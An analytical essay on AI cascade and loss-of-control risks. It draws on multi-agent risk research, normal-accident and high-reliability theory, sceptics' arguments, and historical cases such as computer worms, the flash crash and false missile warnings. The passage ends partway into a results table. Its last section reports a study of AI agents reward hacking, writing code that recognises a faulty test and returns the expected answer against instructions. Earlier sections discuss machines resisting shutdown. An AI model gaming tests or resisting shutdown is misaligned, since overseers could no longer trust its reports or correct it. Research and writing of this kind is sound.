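Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the most detailed version of this view for AI agents. They sort failures by what the agents are trying to do:

- **Miscoordination**: agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when one self-driving car pulls right for an ambulance and another pulls left.
- **Conflict**: agents with different goals reach a result that leaves some of them worse off than necessary and benefits nobody.
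- **Collusion**: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

One of their examples shows why making each agent obedient isn't enough. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. This serves the user well, but if everyone's assistant did it, the restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody meant to keep. Every agent here pursues the goal its user gave it, and the harm comes from their combined actions. The view that machines could act beyond correction, by contrast, is mostly about machines that pursue the wrong goal.

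Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can cause such failures. Agents may hold private information, or be unable to make promises that others can trust. Competition and training may favour bad behaviour. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, which they call emergent agency. It may also be open to new kinds of attack. The other two are closest to Perrow's ideas. Network effects are large changes in a group's behaviour that follow from small changes in its members or in who is connected to whom. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another.

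AI agents can make new connections, whereas the pipes in Perrow's example of a nuclear plant stay where the engineers put them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that in many of the year's cybersecurity incidents, agents interacted through channels that nobody had approved. An engineer placing such a system on Perrow's chart could not be sure of having found all its connections. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also points out that tests of individual agents cannot predict cascades.

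A list of risk factors doesn't show how often the failures happen. When Hammond and colleagues wrote, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, and many of them worked under close control, such as in automated warehouses.

### Why copies of one model can fail together

Training an AI model costs far more than copying it, so a developer may run millions of copies. Suppose 1,000 agents handle a company's messages, and each has a 1% chance of mishandling a certain unusual message. If their errors are independent, about ten agents will mishandle it, and the chance that more than 30 will is less than one in a million. If all 1,000 are copies that respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none will mishandle it and a 1% chance that all will. The average is ten errors in both cases, so a test that measured only the average error rate would not reveal the difference.

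Scharre makes the same comparison between soldiers and weapons. People make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Real AI agents probably fall between fully independent and identical behavior, because copies of one model see different information and their answers vary somewhat by chance. Still, *Guardrails Between Agents* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that agents built on the same model make correlated choices, so one poor decision tends to repeat across many of them.

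When copies of a system fail together, the failures share a cause rather than causing each other, so they are not strictly a chain reaction. But they can start one in many places at once. At k = 0.5, a single failure leads to two in total, which few people would notice, while 1,000 simultaneous failures lead to about 2,000. Damping can limit the failures that follow but can't prevent the initial 1,000.

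Similarity also has some advantages. A developer who finds a fault can correct every copy with one update. Hammond and colleagues add that agents built on the same model may predict each other more easily, which could help them cooperate. Using a mixture of models protects against shared faults but gives up some of these advantages.

### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that should have failed by this reasoning but mostly didn't. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) start from the prevailing view that organisations doing dangerous, tightly coupled work under time pressure will mostly "fail spectacularly at some point", then describe flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews do such work routinely. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*,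 add air traffic control and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant, and find the same unexpectedly high reliability.

Their explanation is that people can make a hazardous system safe through backups, constant training, attention to near-accidents and a commitment to safety at every level. Rochlin and colleagues expected the carriers to have a steep military hierarchy that followed procedure strictly, and were surprised at how flexibly the crews worked from day to day. This suggests a way around Perrow's dilemma about control, since an organisation may be able to keep central authority and still let the people on the spot adapt.

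Scharre cites the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarines certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many countries could run all their autonomous weapons to this standard. Soviet and Russian submarines, for instance, have had far more accidents.

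Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near-accidents in the nuclear forces, and thought Perrow's explained them better. But he grants in the book's closing passage that the military performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*), and high-reliability theorists could say much the same.

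It is harder to see how their methods would work for AI agents. A carrier's crew practises similar launches and landings over and over, but AI developers often replace their models within months, so a lesson from one model's near-accident may not apply to the next. Training also helps only if people have time to apply it.

### What each theory predicts

The two theories are less opposed than they sound. Perrow accepts that effort makes accidents rarer, and high-reliability theorists don't promise that accidents will never happen. Both theories are consistent with a long period without accidents and also with a disaster, since a high-reliability theorist can always say that the organisation turned out not to be reliable. But they lead to different expectations about the details of a case.

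| | Normal accidents | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| How serious failures start | Small faults combine, though nobody did anything seriously wrong | Someone neglected training, backups or warning signs |
| What extra safeguards do | Some create new ways to fail | They reduce failures if people maintain them well |
| What experience does | It helps little unless designers loosen or simplify the system | Failures become rarer with practice |
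| Similar technology in different hands | Similar records | Very different records |

The submarines support the high-reliability view on the last two rows. For cascades between machines, the most important evidence is what stopped them. The high-reliability theorists gain support if trained people usually noticed in time, and Perrow does if cascades stopped only when they ran out of targets or reached a break that designers had built in.

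The number of opportunities for failure also matters. In an example of Scharre's, a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces in each encounter with them would do so about 200 times over two million encounters. An organisation can be highly reliable by any ordinary standard and still have regular accidents if its machines act often enough.

### The scale of the disasters

Perrow used "catastrophe" to mean an accident that kills hundreds of people at once or contaminates a large area, and he thought even this was hard to bring about. Hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like Bhopal's, but only one had happened, because a leak is that deadly only when the wind carries it into a crowded neighbourhood that has had no warning. He was also reassured when the computer faults of the year 2000 stayed isolated, and concluded that the world was "not as tightly coupled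 as many of us thought". A single plant may be tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to everything else, and when something fails, people often find ways around it that no engineer had planned.

Hammond and colleagues likewise say they chose examples on "a more modest scale" than the existential catastrophes other writers discuss. Most of the cascades in this literature would cost money, cut off services or kill people in one place, and the rest of the world could help repair the damage.

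Tight coupling alone doesn't explain how a cascade could cause extinction, because it doesn't explain why the last survivors would die. The cascade would have to set off something much more destructive, most obviously a nuclear war, and even that might not kill everyone. A loss of control would be permanent only if people couldn't take control back after the cascade ended, and Perrow's theory doesn't explain why they couldn't.

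## The view that fears of runaway machines are misplaced

Sceptics make four main arguments, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others. The first is that stories of runaway machines are very old and have not come true. The second is that intelligence doesn't make a machine want power, and that engineers find and fix faults as they build. The third is that institutions take up new technology slowly enough to adapt to it. The fourth is that the people who warn of disaster often gain from warning.

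Some other sceptical claims are out of date. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed a sudden takeover by AI partly on the grounds that AI could handle only narrow problems that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. By May 2026 the AI model Claude was writing 80% of the code that its developer, Anthropic, was adding to its own software, according to a figure cited in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Writing software on that scale requires stepwise reasoning. Pinker's other arguments don't depend on what AI could do in 2019.

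### An old story retold

Pinker calls these warnings "tech prophecy" and traces them back through the Romantic poets' revolt against factories to Faust, Pandora and Prometheus. He heard one himself in 1976, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's graduate class not to work on automatic speech recognition, arguing that its only conceivable use was government surveillance.

Pinker thinks such prophets are wrong because they ignore laws, norms and institutions. In his view, institutions explain nearly all the variation in freedom of thought, and technology almost none. Governments jailed and guillotined Enlightenment thinkers when people wrote with quills, while in the internet age television comedians insult the American president every night.

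Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, argues that Norbert Wiener's fears were misplaced. In a speech in late 1959, Wiener granted that Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule people had not come true, but argued that machines had since advanced so far that this time was different. Newspapers presented him as a better-educated Butler. The newsletter points out that Wiener's prophecies did not come true either, and that people are now saying again that this time is different. One reader drew the opposite conclusion, commenting that if people have foreseen the problem for so long, the concern is probably well grounded.

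Neither inference is strong. The age of a story about some danger is evidence only if people would be more or less likely to keep telling it if the danger were real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, there is perhaps a 90% chance that people would have been telling such stories since Butler's day. If it isn't, the chance might still be 80%, since disaster stories, as Pinker says, can always find an audience. On learning how old the stories are, this person should raise their estimate from 10% to about 11%. Pinker's explanation of the stories' appeal is a good reason to ignore their age, but not to treat it as a sign of safety.

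The warnings were not independent, either. Wiener had read Butler, and I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing, so the many warnings may reflect only a few separate judgements. Butler and Wiener were also mostly worried about machines that nobody could yet build. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone flew, and the lack of aeroplanes in that time was no evidence about whether one would work. Warnings about technologies that people later built are a fairer test.

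### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, people often want to dominate their rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains. A computer has no such history, so it could be extremely intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, made a similar argument against Wiener. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," and that it has no will.

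This is a good argument against the power-hungry robots of films. But Pinker's premise is close to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from which Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. The machine that Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro describe has no wish to dominate anybody, and resists being switched off only because that would stop it reaching its goal. So Pinker needs to show that machines won't reason this way, and he can't do that just by pointing out that they lack ambition. He could more plausibly argue that real machines won't pursue their goals so single-mindedly, though whether they will is an open question.

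Pinker considers machines that do harm by accident, such as one that keeps the water behind a dam at the right level by flooding a town. He calls these stories self-refuting because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He considers understanding a speaker's intentions part of intelligence.

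Pinker's point about the machine is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A machine could understand that its owners wanted the town kept dry without wanting that itself. His argument is stronger for everyday requests. Developers train today's AI models to act on what users mean, and the models usually do, unlike the genies and monkey's paws in Wiener's examples. It is still disputed whether this training gives a model the goal its developers intended or only the behaviour they reward.

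Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, expects people to manage the dangers as they arise. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) lays out the premises of the argument he made on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argued that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argued that people have found countermeasures to each technological breakthrough throughout history. Because new AI methods spread quickly through the industry, he expects nobody to keep a decisive lead for long.

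Spam filters work well partly because a message that gets through usually does little harm, and the filter's makers can learn from it. LeCun's case is strong for dangers of that sort, but weaker if a single failure could be permanent or if the fault is in the assistant itself.

The best evidence that people learn from mistakes is in Pinker's essay. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accidents and changed rules and designs. The AI researcher Rohin Shah extends this reasoning to AI. He expects AI systems to fail in ways short of extinction before they fail in ways that cause it, and presumes that people will learn from the earlier failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that sets out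 to rebut the sceptics. They reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. Their argument supports taking precautions but gives no reason to think Shah is wrong about the order of events.

A better reply is that people learn from small failures only if they recognise them as failures. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, engineers who run 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Once the system is doing a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. The engineers will soon find the cause if each instance is small and visible, as Pinker and Shah expect, but people won't learn anything from a fault they don't recognise as a failure, however often it happens. Small failures also teach people how to prevent a large one only if the causes are similar.

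### Institutions that adopt slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against fears of runaway machines in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that those effects will be minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

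Narayanan and Kapoor reason that a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes much. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of an invention and a code editor built on one as an example of an innovation. Individuals then start using the product, and eventually organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both the benefits and the risks to come mainly from people putting AI to use, so they think their argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit.

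The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence in a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

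The AI Futures Project thinks these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace of adoption. Many doctors didn't wait for their hospitals' approval. One study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project cares most about adoption by governments, armies and AI companies. Anthropic's 80% figure supports its view of AI companies, because a company that hands most of its programming to an AI model is not held back by hospitals' caution.

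Slow adoption elsewhere is compatible with this. In November 2026 the writer Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). At a conference in Seoul that July, Narayanan observed that AI researchers and software engineers had faced the question of how to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising did (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

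Slow adoption helps more against some dangers than others. It helps a good deal against Butler's worry that people will come to depend on machines they can't give up, since that takes wide use over many years. It also leaves fewer connected machines for a fault to reach, which keeps k down. It does much less to stop someone from starting a chain reaction. If 100 organisations each have an independent 2% chance of letting an AI agent run something dangerous without supervision in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%, even though the average organisation is very careful.

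Narayanan has since qualified the argument, saying in the Seoul talk that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He is probably right about jobs, but a machine that its developers could not correct would be dangerous even before it replaced any workers outside the laboratory.

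Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the side of Mount Everest. The essay *ai is not normal technology* adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

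Pinker and "AI as Normal Technology" both rely on institutions to keep machines under control. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), thought that institutions were where people lost control of machines. He was a student at Berkeley in December 1964, when a protester urged the crowd to throw their bodies on the gears of "the machine", meaning the university. One of Winner's themes is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the techniques they already have. A small example would be a hospital that bought scheduling software and then shortened its appointments to the length the software handled best.

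Winner's account does not depend on machines that resist correction, and in that respect he agrees with the sceptics. But an institution that has changed its goals to fit its machines may have nobody left who wants to correct them, and slow adoption would only make the change harder to notice. Narayanan shares some of this concern. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) deny that AI inherently tends towards replacing people, but they think economic incentives and the culture of computer science are pushing research too far in that direction.

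### Warnings that serve those who issue them

In autumn 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described a plan for AI laws from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Investors are another possible audience for warnings, since a technology that could escape human control must also be very powerful. Salvaggio discusses the talk of an "intelligence explosion" alongside Anthropic's share sale that November, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion.

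*Strange Stability* (2026), by the historian of science Benjamin Wilson, describes an earlier group of experts with hidden interests. According to a review by the technology researcher J. Nathan Matias, Cold War scientists advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became famous for a Scientific American article opposing a new weapon. Their first draft had supported it, but the magazine's editors steered them towards the opposite conclusion. Both had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias also cites another reviewer, Commander Michael Axel, who argues that scientists became especially influential over nuclear weapons because policymakers feel pressed to rely on experts' forecasts about weapons that countries rarely use. Policymakers face the same pressure with any catastrophe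 that has never happened.

These are good reasons to distrust an expert's word, but not to believe the opposite. Bethe and Garwin's contracts could not affect whether the weapon would work, which depended on physics and engineering. If a company would warn of disaster whether or not the danger was real, its warning tells a listener nothing about the danger, and the listener must judge from other evidence. The warning would be a reason to think the danger less likely only if the company tended to warn more when there was no danger, which hardly anyone claims.

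Both sides also have financial interests. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, when he told the public not to fear them. *Don't Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026) describes a company valued at $1 billion that has an obvious reason to be reassuring. Matias admits that independent researchers like himself are also making a financial argument when they call for independent testing of AI. But money can't explain where the fear came from, because Butler was a sheep farmer with no machines to sell, and Wiener was warning about automation long before it could attract a trillion dollars in investment.

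Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are inconsistent about the sceptics' motives. In their introduction they promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of the sceptics, but they later take the better position that they cannot in good faith judge whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence. The research organisation METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, because it said the evidence might help competitors. Readers have to take the estimate partly on trust, so it is reasonable to ask who paid for it. Motives also matter when judging a proposed law, because it could be written mainly to protect the company that suggested it even if the danger is real. Sacks could therefore be right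 about Amodei's plan whether or not the machines are dangerous.

On 18 November 2026 Pinker was among the signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest about such interests that the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Nate Soares, who believes AI could escape control, also signed, but the wording doesn't commit signers to that belief. Pinker's signature is therefore no evidence that he has changed his mind about runaway machines.

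### Where the two sides part

Narayanan and Kapoor remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. This makes it hard for either side to see where they disagree. Koçak and colleagues tried to locate the disagreements by breaking down what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026.

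Two AI models, DeepSeek and Claude, each broke the guests' remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model, GPT-4.1, combined the two versions. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, values and definitions. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Two people checked 200 of the chains of reasoning, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them.

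Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic chain with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models judged that 7,526 pairs (82%) were contradictory. In those contradictory pairs, the models found 12,761 "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns below would match.

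| Type of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. So the two sides mostly disagree about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and much less about the present state of the technology or what outcome would be good. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the disagreements were about values.

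The count of 12,761 disagreements is a little misleading, because they all come from repeatedly pairing the same 193 conclusions. After the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated excess of disagreements about cause and effect was still between 6 and 17 percentage points. The boundaries between types are also debatable. For example, the models classed the claim that existential risks allow no second chance as a current fact, though it could equally be a forecast. Guests on one podcast, many of them scientists and engineers, may also argue about values less than other people do. The study does not show who is right, because the researchers did not judge whether any premise was true.

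One example pairs LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a danger that allows no second attempt. The models found four more disagreements between them, all of which would disappear if the two agreed on how gradually AI will improve.

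## Do failures that spread between machines stop by themselves?

LeCun and Yampolskiy interpret the history of countermeasures very differently. That history includes several well-documented failures of fast automatic systems, all of which ended. Every chain reaction ends eventually, so it matters more how far each one got and whether it was stopped by a designed safeguard, a natural limit, human intervention, or luck.

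### Three worms

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet. According to Spafford's hour-by-hour reconstruction in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), it started at about 5 p.m. and had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT by midnight. Within hours it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO (1989).

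To limit the number of copies, Morris made the worm check whether each machine already had one. If it did, the worm was meant to move on. But Morris feared that administrators would program their computers to falsely report a copy, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. He therefore made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in one night. If a machine already had the worm, that many attempts would add about 32 copies, all competing for the same processor.

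The worm crashed machines by overloading them, but the overload also led to its discovery, when staff at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on one computer. A worm that put less load on machines might have spread for much longer before anyone looked.

People then stopped it, though not smoothly. A group at Berkeley published a partial fix within twelve hours. At Purdue, Spafford's colleagues found that creating a directory called "sh" in the right place kept the worm out, because it needed that name for one of its own files. But the warnings had to travel over the network the worm was clogging. At 3:34 a.m., someone at Harvard posted three brief instructions for stopping the worm, but they took more than 24 hours to get through. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the fixes. After two days most sites were clean. GAO found no sign of permanent damage,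 but thought a few changes to the worm could have caused a great deal.

The first version of Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001, spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order, and so mostly reached machines that were already infected or could not be. Then somebody changed how the program chose its random numbers, so that each copy tried different addresses. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) counted 359,000 machines infected by this second version in less than 14 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Anyone who had judged the danger from a week of watching the first version would have badly underestimated it.

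The new version stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch, on the 20th of each month, from copying itself to attacking the White House website. Its growth was already slowing as it ran short of targets, but Moore and Shannon think it would have infected more machines without the switch. The attack failed because the worm aimed at one fixed numerical address and checked that something was there before starting, which made the attack trivially easy to disable.

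The worm's date check let it start spreading again on 1 August, and it reached about 275,000 machines by midnight. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown attribute the drop from July mainly to people installing the patch that Microsoft had released in June. If so, nearly two weeks of worldwide publicity had protected only about a quarter of the machines. Moore and Shannon wrote after the July outbreak that the internet had "dodged a bullet" and that its stability depended uncomfortably on luck.

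### Why Slammer took longer than 2.3 minutes

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports, based on traffic records, that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Infections by the earlier Code Red worm had doubled about every 37 minutes.

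The difference came from how the two worms searched for new machines. A copy of Code Red had to wait for each machine to reply before it could send itself, and tried about 11 addresses a second. The whole Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte packet, so a copy could send itself to random addresses without waiting for replies. Early on, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

The doubling time follows roughly from the number of vulnerable machines and the speed of the infection attempts. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses and at least 75,000 vulnerable machines, so about one attempt in 57,000 succeeded. At 4,000 attempts a second, each copy found a victim about every 14 seconds. The number of copies would therefore double in about ten seconds, close to the 8.5 seconds that Moore and colleagues measured.

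Going from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes at 8.5 seconds each. The real worm infected most of its targets within about ten minutes. It was slower than this calculation predicts because of two kinds of damping.

One was a shortage of targets. When half the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of its successful hits are wasted on machines that already have it. The number of infections then follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve that starts out exponential and flattens near the limit. But this alone would have delayed the worm very little. With the same starting speed, it would have infected 90% of its targets after about 2.7 minutes.

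The rest of the delay came from the network. At 4,000 attempts a second, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million packets a second. The actual rate levelled off at a little over 55 million after about three minutes, because the copies were competing for connections that were already full. Some networks failed under the load. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, puts the end of the purely exponential phase earlier, at about 40 seconds.

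Slammer did slow itself down, but this only stretched the outbreak from three minutes to perhaps ten, and the worm still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, many administrators were blocking the worm's traffic. This was easy because the worm used a network port that little else needed. Blocking it relieved the network but prevented almost no infections. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but the people running these 75,000 machines hadn't installed it.

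Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that cash machines failed at Bank of America, as did data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. These failures were side effects of the worm's traffic, since it carried nothing destructive. Moore and colleagues point out that a cleverer worm could have stopped sending traffic after ten minutes and lain dormant on all the machines it had infected. People would then have needed hours or days just to work out that an attack had happened.

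### A five-second pause and a 45-minute loss

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. A joint investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the fall to a fund manager's program that was selling E-minis, futures contracts on a share index.

The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought what it sold for nine minutes and then began selling too. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Soon the high-frequency traders were mostly trading contracts with each other, which raised the volume further without adding any real buyers.

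As a simplified calculation, suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands h times in the next minute. This adds h contracts to the trading volume, which makes the program sell another 0.09 × h. That number is k, and it passes the threshold of 1 once each contract changes hands more than about 11 times. Trading volume stopped measuring how much the market could absorb when machines were trading with machines, although a person might reasonably use it for that purpose.

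At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW, reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The fund manager's program, which had started the trouble, kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose. The pause worked without switching that program off because it broke the link between it and the other programs for long enough that each sale no longer led to more.

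The exchange had designed this pause to deal with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a set level (Institute for Financial Markets, or IFM, 2011). Each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange had expected a somewhat different cascade, but the pause worked on this one as well.

The five-second pause did not cover the whole market. At about the same moment, buyers disappeared for many individual shares, some of which briefly traded at a cent. According to the official report quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, the circuit breakers meant to halt the whole stock market never triggered. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the strangest trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone that way. An advisory committee warned that five seconds might be too short if real news were driving the fall, according to FOW's *US plan to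 prevent another Flash Crash*.

Two years later, on 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had no such brake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new software to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that turned the old program on. The old program split each customer's order into smaller ones and had originally stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted how much had been filled, and nobody had tested the program since.

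The program no longer stopped by itself. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million. This was not strictly a chain reaction, because the orders did not cause one another, but it shows how bad people can be at stopping a fast machine even when they are watching it.

An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up at the opening. Their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop an order. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those as well.

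The SEC notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would probably have caught the fault within seconds.

### False missile warnings

Between 1979 and 1983, three false warnings of nuclear attack could have started a much worse cascade. If one side had launched missiles in response, the other side's sensors would have detected a real attack, giving it a reason to launch as well. Each time, people stopped the cascade before either side launched.

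On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. The number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded that the reports made no sense. The same chip caused another false warning three days later.

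On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alert as false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He later admitted he had not been sure.

In all three cases, people had an independent source of evidence and enough time to use it. Warning systems have traditionally given leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide what to do, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Newer weapons that manoeuvre around sensors can cut this to less than ten minutes. The essay argues that no government is likely to let an AI model decide on a nuclear launch, because leaders won't give up so important a decision. It warns that faster weapons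 will rush the people making that decision.

Counting the alarms that came to nothing can also mislead. If one of them had led to a nuclear war, there might be no one left to record it, so survivors will always find a record without a disaster. The intermediate steps are better evidence, because people would have survived many of those. If false alarms had often led to bombers leaving for their targets, for example, historians would probably know of several cases. In these three false alarms, the response went no further than alerts, running engines and a few aircraft in the air, which counts in favour of the officers and their procedures.

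### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

The worms and trading programs followed fixed instructions. AI agents can also pick up behaviour by reading each other's work, and Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial AI models, with each agent counted once for every round it played.

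Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions were not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results.

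| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
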